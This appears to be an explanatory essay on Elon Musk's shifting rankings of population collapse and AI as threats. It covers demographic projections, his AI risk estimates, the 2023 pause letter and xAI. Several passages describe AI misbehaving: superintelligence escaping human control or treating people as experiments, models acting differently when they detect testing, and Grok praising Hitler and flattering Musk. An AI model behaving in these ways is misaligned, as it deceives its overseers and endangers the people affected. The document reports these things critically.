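# Elon Musk's warnings about population collapse and about AI

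## What Musk has said about the two dangers, and how he ranked them

Elon Musk, the entrepreneur behind the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has warned for years about two dangers. He has called a collapsing birth rate the biggest danger facing civilization, and he has called artificial intelligence (AI) a threat to humanity's existence. The two warnings are in tension, since only one danger can be the biggest, and the warning about AI is also in tension with his business. Musk helped found the AI company OpenAI in 2015 and founded another, xAI, in 2023. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, became SpaceX's AI division after SpaceX bought it in 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*, described Musk raising billions of dollars for xAI while he put the odds of AI going bad at 10 to 20 percent.

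The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. Replacement level is the rate at which a population stays the same size in the long run, ignoring migration, and is about 2.1 in countries with low child mortality. Musk mostly talks about "the birth rate", and he uses "population collapse" for the fall in population he expects low birth rates to cause. Demographers usually call this population decline. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. xAI competes to build these models, and Musk's fears about AI concern what their successors may become.

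### From 2017 to 2021

Musk has worried publicly about population since at least 6 July 2017, when he tweeted that the world's population was "accelerating towards collapse" and that few people seemed to notice or care. Berenson (2017), in *Elon Musk Says the World’s Population Is ‘Accelerating Towards Collapse’*, explained that he was responding to a *New Scientist* article, which argued that half the world's countries already had fertility below replacement level and that the population boom would go into reverse by 2076. The tweet did not rank the two dangers, but at that time Musk put AI first. He had already called it the "biggest existential threat" to humankind, as Clancy (2017) recalled in March of that year in *Why Elon Musk Worries About Artificial Intelligence*. Nine days after the tweet, he told a meeting of American state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a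 civilization", according to Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*.

Two years later, Musk ranked population collapse first, on the condition that AI turned out to be benevolent. He was debating Jack Ma, then chairman of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in August 2019. The two men disagreed almost completely about AI. Ma said that humans could never create anything smarter than themselves. Musk answered that AI would be much smarter than the smartest human, and he compared Ma's lack of fear to "famous last words". When Ma remarked that the human brain was the best resource on earth, Musk brought up the birth rate. Bloomberg's *When Elon Met Jack* (2019) quotes his full sentence, which begins "Assuming AI is fine, assuming there's a benevolent AI" and then names population collapse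 as the biggest problem the world will face in 20 years. To the usual reply that immigration can fill the gap, he said, "Yeah like from where?" Bloomberg's *The Time a Jet-Lagged Musk Made Alibaba’s Jack Ma Sound Grounded* noted that population was just about the only subject on which he and Ma agreed.

In his Shanghai ranking, Musk assumed that AI would be benevolent. Leaving out that condition, which is easy to do when quoting him, changes the meaning of his sentence. With the condition, he was ranking only the dangers other than AI, so someone who thought AI was by far the worse danger could have said the same thing.

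By 2021 Musk had dropped the condition, but he hedged in other ways. In July he tweeted that population collapse was "potentially the greatest risk to the future of civilization". In December, at a *Wall Street Journal* event, he called it "one of the biggest risks to civilization", though he also predicted that civilization would "crumble" unless people had more children. *Elon Musk believes ‘civilization will crumble’ if people don’t have more babies* (Hou, 2021) reported both remarks. The best-known wording of Musk's claim dates from 2022, but by then he had voiced the worry for more than four years and had put population collapse at or near the top of his list since Shanghai.

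### The rankings of 2022

In 2022 Musk made the claim more often and in its strongest forms. In March, Mathias Döpfner, chief executive of the German publisher Axel Springer, asked him about his biggest fear. Musk named three existential threats, starting with the birth rate, which he said "might be the single biggest threat" to the future of human civilization. *Elon Musk reveals the three things that he think could end humanity* (Herbert, 2022) gives the other two as "artificial intelligence going wrong" and religious extremism. Musk left out climate change because he expected humanity to solve it sooner or later. He also dismissed the United Nations' population estimates, saying they "don't make any sense".

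In his answer to Döpfner, Musk treated AI and the birth rate as threats of the same class and did not assume that AI would turn out well, though he still said "might". In June he dropped that qualifier and wrote of low fertility on Twitter, "It’s a bigger risk than AI, so I’d put it at #1." He added that humanity would cease to exist if the trends continued. Republic World's *Elon Musk ranks low birth rate first among his biggest worries* (2022) reported the tweet on 16 June. The tweet is Musk's clearest ranking of the two dangers, since he put one above the other without any condition about how AI would develop.

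The sentence that people quote most often followed within weeks, in a tweet Musk posted on 7 July 2022: "A collapsing birth rate is the biggest danger civilization faces by far." *Fortune* reproduced the tweet that day in *Elon Musk responds to news he has secret twin babies* (Hetzner, 2022), and Teslarati (2022), a news site that follows Musk's companies, also covered it as that day's news. *Population collapse due to low birth rates a bigger risk than climate*, a report from August 2022 in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, gave the same date. *Top labor economist says don't believe the AI doom narrative* (Ivanova, 2024), which *Fortune* published in February 2024, mistakenly placed the tweet "last summer", which would mean 2023, but in October 2024 Fortune (2024) again gave the year as 2022.

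Musk wrote the tweet ranking AI far below birth rates before he founded xAI, and about eight months before he signed the pause letter in March 2023. That open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, quoted his later explanation that he had wanted to put his view on record. Ivanova's dating wrongly places the tweet a few months after he signed this urgent warning about AI. Because the tweet came earlier, it doesn't support the argument that he played down AI once he had an AI company to promote.

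Musk gave two more rankings that year. Young reports in *Elon Musk says 'the biggest threat' mankind is currently facing* that the hosts of the Full Send Podcast, a show run by a group of online pranksters, asked him for the biggest threat to mankind "right now". He named population collapse, and when they raised nuclear war, he still put the low birth rate ahead. Young's account does not mention AI. On 26 August (the date given by Business Standard), Musk tweeted that population collapse was "a much bigger risk to civilization than global warming". Berger (2022) notes in *Elon Musk might have it backwards* that Musk added in parentheses that he did consider global warming a major risk. The tweet does not show where he ranked AI.

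### The comparison of October 2024, and the warnings since

Musk gave both warnings in May 2024. At an event with the financier Michael Milken, he urged everyone in the audience to have at least three children. He had recently written that "America is trending towards extinction", after US fertility fell to its lowest level since records began in the 1930s. *Elon Musk's doomerist hobby is falling to sleep at night* (Hetzner, 2024) covered both remarks. Later that month, he told the VivaTech conference in Paris by video link that AI was his biggest fear, according to CNN's *Elon Musk says AI will take all our jobs* (Kelly, 2024). Gizmodo also reported this remark. When Döpfner asked him about his biggest fear two years earlier, Musk started with the birth rate.

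Musk compared the two dangers directly again on 29 October 2024, when Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE competitions, interviewed him for an investment summit in Riyadh. New Atlas' *Elon Musk* has the fullest set of quotations. Musk called AI "a significant existential threat" and "probably the most significant near-term threat", and named global population collapse as the longer-term one. He said that at current birth rates South Korea was heading for about a third of its present population and Europe for about half, even if fertility suddenly returned to 2.1 children per woman.

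The National's *There is 20 per cent chance AI goes bad* (2024) summarized this answer as Musk finding population decline "an even greater concern over the longer term". But Musk sorted the dangers by when they would arrive and did not say which was larger. His answer still differs from his June 2022 tweet, in which he put the birth rate at number one without mentioning time.

Musk seems to have last compared the two dangers in public in Riyadh. He speaks and posts so often that a later comparison may well exist, but his reported remarks from 2025 and 2026 address one danger at a time. On Fox News in 2025, the presenter Bret Baier asked him what kept him up at night. Musk thought for twelve seconds, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Says Shrinking Birth Rates Keep Him Up at Night*, then said that he worried about a lot of things and named the birth rate first. Unless it changed, he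 said, "civilization will disappear". He added "Humanity is dying" and moved on to the strength of America, according to NewsNation's *Musk says ‘civilization will disappear’ unless birth rates change*. The Daily Beast called the falling birth rate his "biggest fear", though Musk had only put it first in a list of worries.

He has kept up the birth-rate warnings since, mostly in short posts on X. In December 2024 he wrote that Singapore and many other countries were "going extinct". On 24 August 2026, after Singapore's prime minister announced new payments and childcare leave for parents, Musk responded, "Humans are disappearing." AsiaOne's *Elon Musk weighs in again after warning Singapore was 'going extinct'* (2026) noted that Singapore's total fertility rate had dropped to 0.87, well under half of replacement level. In October 2026 he commented on a post about countries whose birth rates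 had fallen below Japan's, and wrote that a great many cultures were dying out. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported that remark in *Маск заявил о вымирании многих культур* (2026), along with his statement in August that the world's largest economies were on a path to extinction.

Musk kept warning about AI over the same months, but he sounded more resigned. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that the risk from AI and robots was "not zero" but that he had decided to look on the bright side (transcript, *Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). In October, according to Kolinichenko's report for the Russian broadcaster Vesti (*Маск*, 2026), Musk told his biographer Walter Isaacson that AI might threaten humanity's existence and that he could do nothing to stop it.

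### How much each ranking claims

Sorted by strength and by what Musk assumed about AI, his rankings fall out as follows.

| What Musk claimed | When |
|---|---|
| AI is the greatest risk | Governors' meeting, July 2017 |
| Population collapse is the biggest problem, assuming that AI is benevolent | Shanghai debate, August 2019 |
| Low birth rates or population collapse may be the biggest risk | Tweet, July 2021; Döpfner interview, March 2022 |
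| Low birth rates are one of the biggest risks | *Wall Street Journal* event, December 2021 |
| Low birth rates are a bigger risk than AI | Tweet, June 2022 |
| Low birth rates or population collapse are the biggest danger, with AI unmentioned | Tweet, July 2022; Full Send Podcast, 2022 |
| AI is the main near-term threat, and population collapse the longer-term one | Riyadh interview, October 2024 |

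Musk thus ranked falling birth rates above AI explicitly and without qualification in only one tweet. His July 2022 tweet calling them the biggest danger "by far" implies the same ranking but doesn't mention AI. Both tweets date from the summer of 2022. Before and after that summer, he qualified the ranking or ordered the dangers differently, so "Musk thinks falling birth rates are worse than AI" is a fair report of his position in mid-2022 but a doubtful one for any other time.

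Musk has also changed his account of when the population danger will arrive. In Shanghai he described it as a problem 20 years away. On the podcast in 2022 he called it the biggest threat "right now", and in Riyadh two years later he again placed it behind AI, as a longer-term threat. Fertility had not recovered in between; in the United States it reached a record low in 2023. But Musk's timeline for AI had become very short. In the Riyadh interview he said that AI might be able to do anything a human can do within a year or two, and almost any demographic change is long-term by comparison.

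## How low birth rates could end a civilization, and what the numbers show

Musk's warning about population has four parts: fertility stays below replacement level, each generation is therefore smaller than the one before, old people come to outnumber the workers who support them, and eventually a culture or the whole species disappears. Musk argues for the early parts, usually by citing national birth rates, and he has given figures for where those rates lead in South Korea and Europe. He mostly asserts the last part, and his claim that "civilization will disappear" follows only if fertility stays low for centuries. He includes that condition ("unless it changes", "if the trends continue"), but he gives no reason in his best-known remarks to think fertility will stay low for that long.

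### The arithmetic of shrinking generations

The size of each generation is roughly the size of its parents' generation multiplied by the total fertility rate and divided by 2.1. The calculations below assume 30 years per generation and no migration.

At a fertility rate of 1.6, each generation is 76 percent as large as the last, so 100 people have 76 children, 58 grandchildren and 44 great-grandchildren. At Singapore's rate of 0.87, 100 people have 41 children and 17 grandchildren.

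| | Rate of 1.6 | Rate of 0.87 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each generation compared with the last | 76% | 41% |
| Time for numbers to halve | about 76 years | about 24 years |
| Time for 8.2 billion people to become one million | about 1,000 years | about 300 years |
| People in the parents' generation per 100 in the children's | 131 | 241 |

These calculations hold only if fertility never recovers. In the slower case, it has to stay at 1.6 for 33 generations. Thirty-three generations ago was the eleventh century, when nobody could have predicted today's birth rates.

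The same arithmetic gives a rough check on Musk's Riyadh figures for South Korea (a third of its present population) and Europe (half). *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that South Korea's rate is still around 0.8. At that rate, a generation is 38 percent the size of its parents', so "about a third" is close if fertility then returns to 2.1. His figure for Europe looks too low. Halving in one generation takes a rate of 1.05, and Europe's overall rate is higher. At 1.5, halving takes two generations.

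### Why the world's population is still growing

World population can keep growing for decades after fertility drops below replacement, because so many people are now young. Imagine a country of six million where everyone lives to 90, with one million people over 60, two million between 30 and 60, and three million under 30. If women there have 1.6 children each on average, 2.3 million babies are born over the next 30 years while the one million oldest people die, so the population rises to 7.3 million. It slips to 7.0 million over the next 30 years and drops to 5.4 million in the 30 after that.

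Population momentum is the growth that comes from a youthful age structure. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the number of women of childbearing age at nearly 2.0 billion in 2024 and projected that it would reach about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s. It attributed 79 percent of the world's population growth up to 2054, or around 1.4 billion people, to momentum alone.

Population momentum also prolongs decline, and this is the best argument for Musk's urgency. In countries whose populations have already peaked, the United Nations expects the number of women of childbearing age to shrink by a third between 2024 and 2054. In 18 countries and areas, the population would probably keep falling even if fertility rebounded substantially. Every decade of low births leaves fewer potential mothers for a later recovery. Aris reports that Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan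 Kim Yong, warned parliament that over time the trend would become "practically impossible to reverse".

### The United Nations projections and their critics

In its central projection, the United Nations expects world population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The peak is likely to come between the mid-2060s and 2100, but there is a one-in-five chance that it will not come this century. These figures were still current in October 2026, when the UN Population Division listed the 2024 edition of its projections as its flagship report.

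Musk's dismissal of the UN's estimates was too strong, but the UN has been revising its projections toward his view. In 2013 it put the chance that population growth would end this century at about 30 percent, and it now puts it at 80 percent. It has also cut its projection of the population in 2100 by about 700 million since 2013.

Critics with more detailed objections question the UN's assumption that fertility will rise slightly in many countries where women have fewer than two children on average. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) gives reason to doubt this assumption. It examined 55 countries and territories where fertility had dropped below 1.5 children per woman by 2006. The rate later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point in 40 of them, but in 32 of those 40 it has since fallen back below 1.5. Much of the apparent recovery came from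 timing. When women put off having children, the yearly rate drops below the number they will eventually have, and when the delay stops lengthening, the rate rises again without anyone having a larger family.

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick go further. They write in *Terra Incognita* (2026) that "humanity is likely below replacement fertility" as of 2026, which neither wars nor pandemics had ever brought about. They put the global replacement level at about 2.20 births per woman rather than 2.1, because more children die young in poor countries, and estimate that the world's fertility rate is now roughly at that level. They also found that 37 countries had recently recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 percent. Aris reports that, on their numbers, world population peaks at about 9 billion around 2056. The UN does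 not expect fertility to fall below replacement for another two decades.

Their claim is plausible, but nobody can yet confirm it. The UN put world fertility at 2.25 in 2024, so if it overestimated births by little more than 2 percent, the true figure was below 2.20. Many poor countries don't count births well enough to rule out an error of that size in either direction. Thompson's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* presents Fernández-Villaverde's case that the world crossed the line earlier, in 2023. The exact year matters little for Musk's argument, since momentum will keep the population growing for decades either way.

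*Thoughts on world population day 2026 and what might come next* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a forecast in *The Lancet* that falls between the two, with the population peaking at 9.73 billion in 2064 (range 8.84 to 10.9 billion). Some serious forecasters therefore agree with Musk that the UN's numbers are too high. But even under the lowest of these central forecasts, more people will be alive in the 2050s than today.

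### Immigration and ageing

Musk's retort about immigration, "from where?", is right for the world as a whole, because migration can't add to the world's population, but mostly wrong for individual countries over the next few decades. The United Nations expects immigration to be the main source of population growth through 2054 in 52 countries and areas, including the United States, Canada and Australia, and to slow the decline in another 50. Migrants can still come from countries with young populations. More than one country in ten, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, has a fertility rate of four or more, and nine countries and areas will probably double their populations by 2054.

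His question gets harder to answer later in the century. More than half of all countries already have fertility rates below replacement. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that the recent fall has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women, the groups forecasters had expected to keep the average up. They estimated a separate trend for each of 236 countries; 219 of those trends point down, and none is levelling off. If these declines continue, the countries that now send migrants will run short of young people too.

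Ageing will come sooner than depopulation. The United Nations expects 2.2 billion people to be 65 or over by the late 2070s, more than the number of children under 18. In the simple generational model, a steady fertility rate of 1.6 leaves 131 people in the parents' generation for every 100 in the children's, and a rate of 0.87 leaves 241. The real burden is lighter because some parents die before or soon after retiring, but it is still heavy. If fertility stays at the same low level, the ratio eventually stops rising. Ageing can badly strain pensions and hospitals, but it would push a society toward disappearance only if the cost of supporting the old drove fertility down further.

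### Decline or collapse

Demographers tend to object to the word "collapse" because of the speed it implies. In the countries already past their peak, the United Nations expects the population to fall by 14 percent over 30 years, or about half a percent a year. Governments have decades to prepare for such a decline by changing retirement ages, closing schools and retraining workers. The UN also sees an advantage in an earlier and lower population peak, since fewer people will need less food, housing and infrastructure.

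Earlier predictions of demographic disaster also give reason for caution. In 1968 Paul and Anne Ehrlich warned in *The Population Bomb* that overpopulation would bring famine. Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future* recounts that they did not foresee the advances in farming and medicine that let the population double to eight billion. The Ehrlichs feared the opposite trend from Musk, but like him they projected it forward without allowing for how people would adapt.

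*Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) notes that two earlier teams of forecasters, Basten, Lutz and Scherbov in 2013 and Vollset and colleagues in 2020, recognized that fertility could fall even lower but reported no results that ended in extinction. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because even the longer of the two forecasts stopped in 2300, well before low fertility could reduce the population to zero. At a constant rate of 1.6, the generational calculation still leaves nearly 700 million people in that year.

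The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, who wrote *After the Spike* (2025), argue that nothing guarantees the decline will stop. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026), they count how many children women born in the same years have over their whole lives, since yearly figures are distorted by when people have children. Where this lifetime number has fallen low, they find, it has not come back up. Government programs can look more successful than they are, they explain, because a baby bonus may persuade couples to have a child sooner, which raises the yearly figures, without changing how many children they end up having. They conclude that persistently low fertility is a likely future.

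The economy does not seem to set a lower limit on birth rates either. When copper runs short, its price rises and mining companies dig more of it. A shortage of children creates no similar incentive for possible parents, who bear most of the cost of a child while everyone benefits from the future taxes and discoveries. *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026) blames modernity for making it easier to have no children and more expensive to have a third. Small changes in family size have large effects. If half of all women have one child fewer, a rate of 1.8 children per woman falls to 1.3.

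But the lack of a guaranteed floor does not show that fertility will stay below replacement for a thousand years. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick write that "we do not know" whether it will recover. Their best guess is only a small rebound from changes in the timing of births, with East Asia staying near 1 child per woman and northern Europe perhaps near 1.5. They allow that a shift in the make-up of the population could change this.

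Such a shift could happen quite fast. Suppose that 1 percent of people belong to a group that has three children per woman, that everyone else has 1.6, and that all children grow up to have families like their parents'. The group becomes a majority in about 220 years. World population stops falling a little before then, at just over a quarter of its starting size, and begins to grow again. Low fertility can therefore cause extinction only if every such group's birth rate falls or its children keep adopting the majority's habits. That may happen, since Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect even very religious societies to sustain only about 1.8 children per woman. But the ending Musk warns of depends on it, and it is a much stronger assumption than low fertility in most countries for the next century.

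### Jones's model of stagnation

The strongest scholarly case for concern is about ideas. In many economic models, living standards rise because people discover new things, and everyone can use a discovery once someone makes it. A larger population has more people to make discoveries. In *The End of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) asked what happens in these models when the population shrinks.

In the simplest version, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people. If that rate is g today and population shrinks at a constant rate n, then after t years knowledge grows at only g × exp(−nt), because there are fewer people to find new ideas. The total growth over all future time is finite and equals g/n, so knowledge levels off at exp(g/n) times its present level.

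If knowledge now grows at 2 percent a year and population shrinks at 1 percent, knowledge levels off at exp(2), or about 7.4, times today's level. Its growth slows to 1 percent after about 70 years and to half a percent after about 140. With a constant population, growth would stay at 2 percent forever.

The ceiling depends on how fast the population shrinks. At a worldwide fertility rate of 1.6, the population shrinks about 0.9 percent a year, which puts the ceiling at roughly nine times today's knowledge. At Singapore's fertility rate, it shrinks 2.9 percent a year and knowledge does not quite double. The ceiling also drops if ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. If each doubling of knowledge cuts the growth that a given number of people can produce to an eighth, knowledge levels off at only 1.9 times today's level, assuming the original 2 percent knowledge growth and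 1 percent population decline.

Jones compares two futures, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, where he teaches. Population and living standards both keep growing in the "Expanding Cosmos", while in the "Empty Planet" population declines and living standards stop rising. A society that waits too long to act can slide into the Empty Planet, and Jones found that even the best policy may then fail to get it out.

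The model uses population as a stand-in for the number of researchers, but the two can diverge for a long time. Doubling the share of people who do research would offset about 70 years of population decline at 1 percent a year. There is room for such an increase because many talented people in poor countries never get the chance to do research, and AI might do some of the work as well. But the share of people in research cannot rise forever, so with human researchers alone, raising it only postpones the ceiling.

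Jones's result gives Musk a real argument that low fertility could do lasting damage, but it does not support his prediction that civilization will "crumble". Living standards in the model stop rising but never fall. The population vanishes only because Jones assumes it shrinks forever, not because of stagnation. In the 7.4-fold case, the last few people know far more than anyone does today and live much better.

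## Musk's AI warnings, the pause letter and the founding of xAI

Low birth rates would take centuries to end a civilization, but Musk thinks humans could lose control of theirs to AI much sooner. He told *The Economist* in July 2026 that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in roughly five years, and that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten, according to the transcript in *Elon Musk on AI*.

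### How Musk thinks AI could go wrong

Musk expects machines to become more intelligent than people, and people to lose control of them as a result. He argues that AI will be further ahead of humans than humans are of chimpanzees, and nobody expects chimpanzees to be in charge. He thinks the outcome then depends on what the machines value. To illustrate this, he said in the 2018 documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* that people building a road don't hate ants, but they destroy an anthill if it is in the way. An AI could likewise destroy humanity without malice if humans happened to obstruct its goal.

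The chimpanzee comparison leaves out the fact that people design AI, whereas chimpanzees did not design humans. A machine far more capable than its makers might still serve them if they gave it the right aims. Musk accepts this, so his hopes depend on getting the machines' values right. The makers would have to do so before they lost control, because they could not correct a mistake afterwards.

He has held this view since at least 2014. That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", and compared AI developers to the man in horror stories who is sure he can control the demon with a pentagram and holy water. In January 2015 he joined Stephen Hawking and dozens of AI experts in signing an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he advised. The mildly worded letter mentioned ending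 disease and poverty and called for research on keeping AI systems safe and under human control. Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research the same month.

In December 2015 Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit, his first attempt to make AI safer by building it. He later testified that OpenAI would not exist if Google co-founder Larry Page had not called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about a potentially sentient AI, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. He told *The Economist* that he had meant OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which had close to a monopoly on AI, but that OpenAI and then Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, had sped up AI instead.

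### The odds he has given

In September 2023 Musk told US senators that AI was a double-edged sword that could do great good but could also destroy civilization (Edgerton, 2023, *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*). He told journalists that day that the chance of AI killing everyone was low but above zero. From 2024 he gave numerical estimates of that chance.

| Occasion | His estimate |
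|---|---|
| Abundance Summit, March 2024 | "About 10% or 20% or something like that" that AI ends humanity |
| Riyadh interview, October 2024 | 10 to 20 percent that AI "goes bad" |
| Joe Rogan's podcast, February 2025 | "Only a 20% chance of annihilation" |
| Senator Ted Cruz's podcast, March 2025 | 20 percent, or maybe 10, that killer robots annihilate humanity, within five to ten years |
| *The Economist*, July 2026 | "Not zero" |

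Musk's estimates barely change, but they describe different events. AI could "go bad" in many ways that leave people alive, and only the estimate he gave Cruz has a deadline. Musk did not explain in these remarks how he reached the range, though at the Abundance Summit he said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology. The figures therefore show how worried Musk was, but they are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. He may not have chosen them to alarm people, since he also calls himself "pathologically optimistic" (Fortune, 2024).

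The summary published with the *Economist* transcript credits Musk with repeating the 10 to 20 percent estimate, but the figure came from his interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes. When she first raised it, he replied that the risk was "not zero". The next time, he talked about the eventual heat death of the universe. When she asked if he would board one of his own rockets at those odds, he said, "Yes, but you can't do anything about it." He seems to have meant that people can't opt out of the risk from AI as they could refuse to board a rocket.

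### The pause letter and the new company

Musk founded xAI before he signed the pause letter, and the public learned of the two in the opposite order.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Musk incorporates X.AI Corp. in Nevada |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute dates its pause letter; the press covers it about a week later |
| 14 April | Newspapers find the Nevada filing and report it |
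| 17 April | Musk tells Fox News that he will build a rival to OpenAI's chatbot, which he calls "TruthGPT" |
| 12 July | Musk publicly launches xAI |
| Early November | xAI announces its first chatbot, Grok |

The letter called for a public, verifiable pause by all the key developers, who would use the time to write shared safety rules audited by outside experts. It called on governments to impose the pause if the developers would not stop. More than a thousand people had signed when the press began covering it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the number later passed 30,000. No major laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

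Musk continued to warn about AI while he prepared to compete in the field. On 16 April, two days after the filing became news, he agreed on Twitter that AI would hit people "like an asteroid", and said he had used his only one-on-one meeting with Barack Obama to push for AI regulation, as Fortune (2023) reported.

Critics accused him of wanting his rivals to stop while he caught up. The terms of the letter lend this some support. It asked for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and xAI was nowhere near that level. Even in November, after the six-month pause would have ended, Grok's first model beat GPT-3.5 but trailed GPT-4 in xAI's own tests. A pause on those terms would have stopped OpenAI from training a more powerful model but left xAI free to hire, buy chips and train.

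But the same terms would have suited every laboratory trailing OpenAI, and thousands of people with no AI company to promote signed too. Musk had been asking for regulation for years before he had a company that would gain from it. The timing shows that he had an undisclosed commercial interest in the pause, which is a fair criticism, but not that he was insincere about the danger.

Musk replied that a pause was never going to happen and that he had signed only to put his view on record. At xAI's launch in July, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it well. Wanting everyone to stop is consistent with competing if they won't, just as governments propose weapons treaties while keeping their arsenals. Musk, however, had started competing 13 days before the date on the letter, and if he already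 believed that a pause was impossible, he gave up nothing by signing.

### A maximally curious AI

Musk argued that curiosity would make his AI safer than OpenAI's. He said that xAI's purpose was to understand the true nature of the universe, and that the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and would seek the truth. In April 2023 he told Fox News that such an AI would be "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe." At xAI's launch in July, he added that humanity is much more interesting than no humanity.

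The second part of Musk's idea is that AI should be honest. He argues that developers who train an AI to give politically acceptable answers are training it to lie. He often cites HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew after receiving orders to hide the purpose of their mission. Honesty is the better half of his proposal, because people can correct an AI more easily if it reports truthfully what it is doing and why.

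The main objection is that an AI could find humans interesting without wanting them to flourish. A curious superintelligence might treat humans as scientists treat laboratory mice, keeping a few for study or subjecting millions to wars and plagues to see how they respond. Musk could reply that humanity is most interesting when left alone, just as biologists learn more from some animals in the wild. Even then, humans would survive only until the AI could use the same land and energy to make something it found more interesting.

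Seeking the truth does not make an AI care about people. It could know exactly what makes them suffer and be indifferent, just as a torturer can use accurate knowledge of pain. Someone would have to give it concern for humans as a separate value, and that concern, rather than truth-seeking, would protect people.

Developers also have to give an AI the values they intend, and xAI's record with Grok is poor. In July 2025, the day before xAI launched Grok 4, the chatbot praised Adolf Hitler in public posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". It has also praised Musk to a suspicious degree, according to *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026). Musk's plan requires xAI to do much better with a system that, unlike Grok, people could not switch off and fix.

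### From the Grok 4 launch to the OpenAI trial

At the Grok 4 launch on 9 July 2025, Musk called the new model smarter than almost all graduate students in every discipline at once. According to Fortune (2025), he predicted that the idea of a human economy would seem "very quaint", like "cavemen throwing sticks into a fire", and wondered what purpose people would have when machines did all the work. He thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not be, because even then he would like to be alive to see it.

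In late April 2026, Musk testified in Oakland, California, in his lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman over the company's shift from nonprofit to for-profit. He said humanity could prevent AI from "killing us all" only by denying control of it to people who wanted to profit from it, Axios reported. He argued that the people building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans in all areas) should not have to produce financial returns. When OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked what he knew about OpenAI's safety procedures, Musk answered that a company seeking profit could not be safe.

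He then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. By the standard he had just set, xAI could not be safe either, though Axios does not report that he drew that conclusion. He did not have to elaborate because SpaceX, which had recently bought xAI, was in the quiet period before its stock market listing, when securities rules limit what a company may say. xAI had started as a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a formal commitment to the public good, but had dropped that status by May 2024, while Musk was already suing OpenAI.

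In the case, which Musk lost, Savitt did not dispute that AI was dangerous, but he asked whether anybody but Musk had ever claimed that the meeting with Obama was about AI safety. He also implied that Musk's worries about safety grew whenever someone else was in charge. That fits Musk's attacks on OpenAI, which began after he left its board in 2018, better than it fits his warnings of 2014, when he had no AI laboratory to lose.

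### "Join the club"

By July 2026 Musk had stopped presenting his part in the race as a way to make AI safe. He told *The Economist* that since everything seemed to accelerate AI, "you can just sort of be sad about it or join the club". Three years earlier he had said he would pause AI if he could, but now he said that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was abundance for all.

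The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* said Musk's decision to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests". He also made a concrete safety proposal in the same interview. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, had suggested that the US government set up a body through which AI companies would test their own models for dangers. Musk wanted China involved too. Leading laboratories, including Chinese ones, would have a week or two to inspect each other's models before release and would report any risks to Washington and Beijing. He said he would even talk to Altman if he had to.

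Competitors have the skill to find dangerous abilities in a model and a motive to look hard, but they also have a motive to exaggerate what they find. Few companies would want a rival to study an unreleased product, and a week or two is a short time to discover whether a model behaves differently when it can detect that it is being tested. Still, unlike most of what Musk has said about safety since 2023, this plan would require xAI to give up some freedom.

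A month later, Musk reportedly gave a simpler justification to employees of Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers and which SpaceX had bought for $60 billion. According to Landymore, citing a report in *The Information*, Musk said at Cursor's first staff meeting under SpaceX that AI models would inevitably become too advanced for humans to control, and that SpaceX's AI division therefore had to build them before other companies did.

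Landymore objected that if loss of control is inevitable, it makes no difference who builds the technology first. But it could matter under Musk's older argument, in which the outcome after humans lose control depends on what the machines value. The first builder might set those values permanently. Musk's remark makes sense on that reading, but it also assumes that xAI can instil good values more reliably than its rivals and that the first superintelligence will stay ahead of later ones. Landymore does not report Musk arguing for either claim, and Grok's behaviour counts against the first.

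### "Dario is right", and what followed

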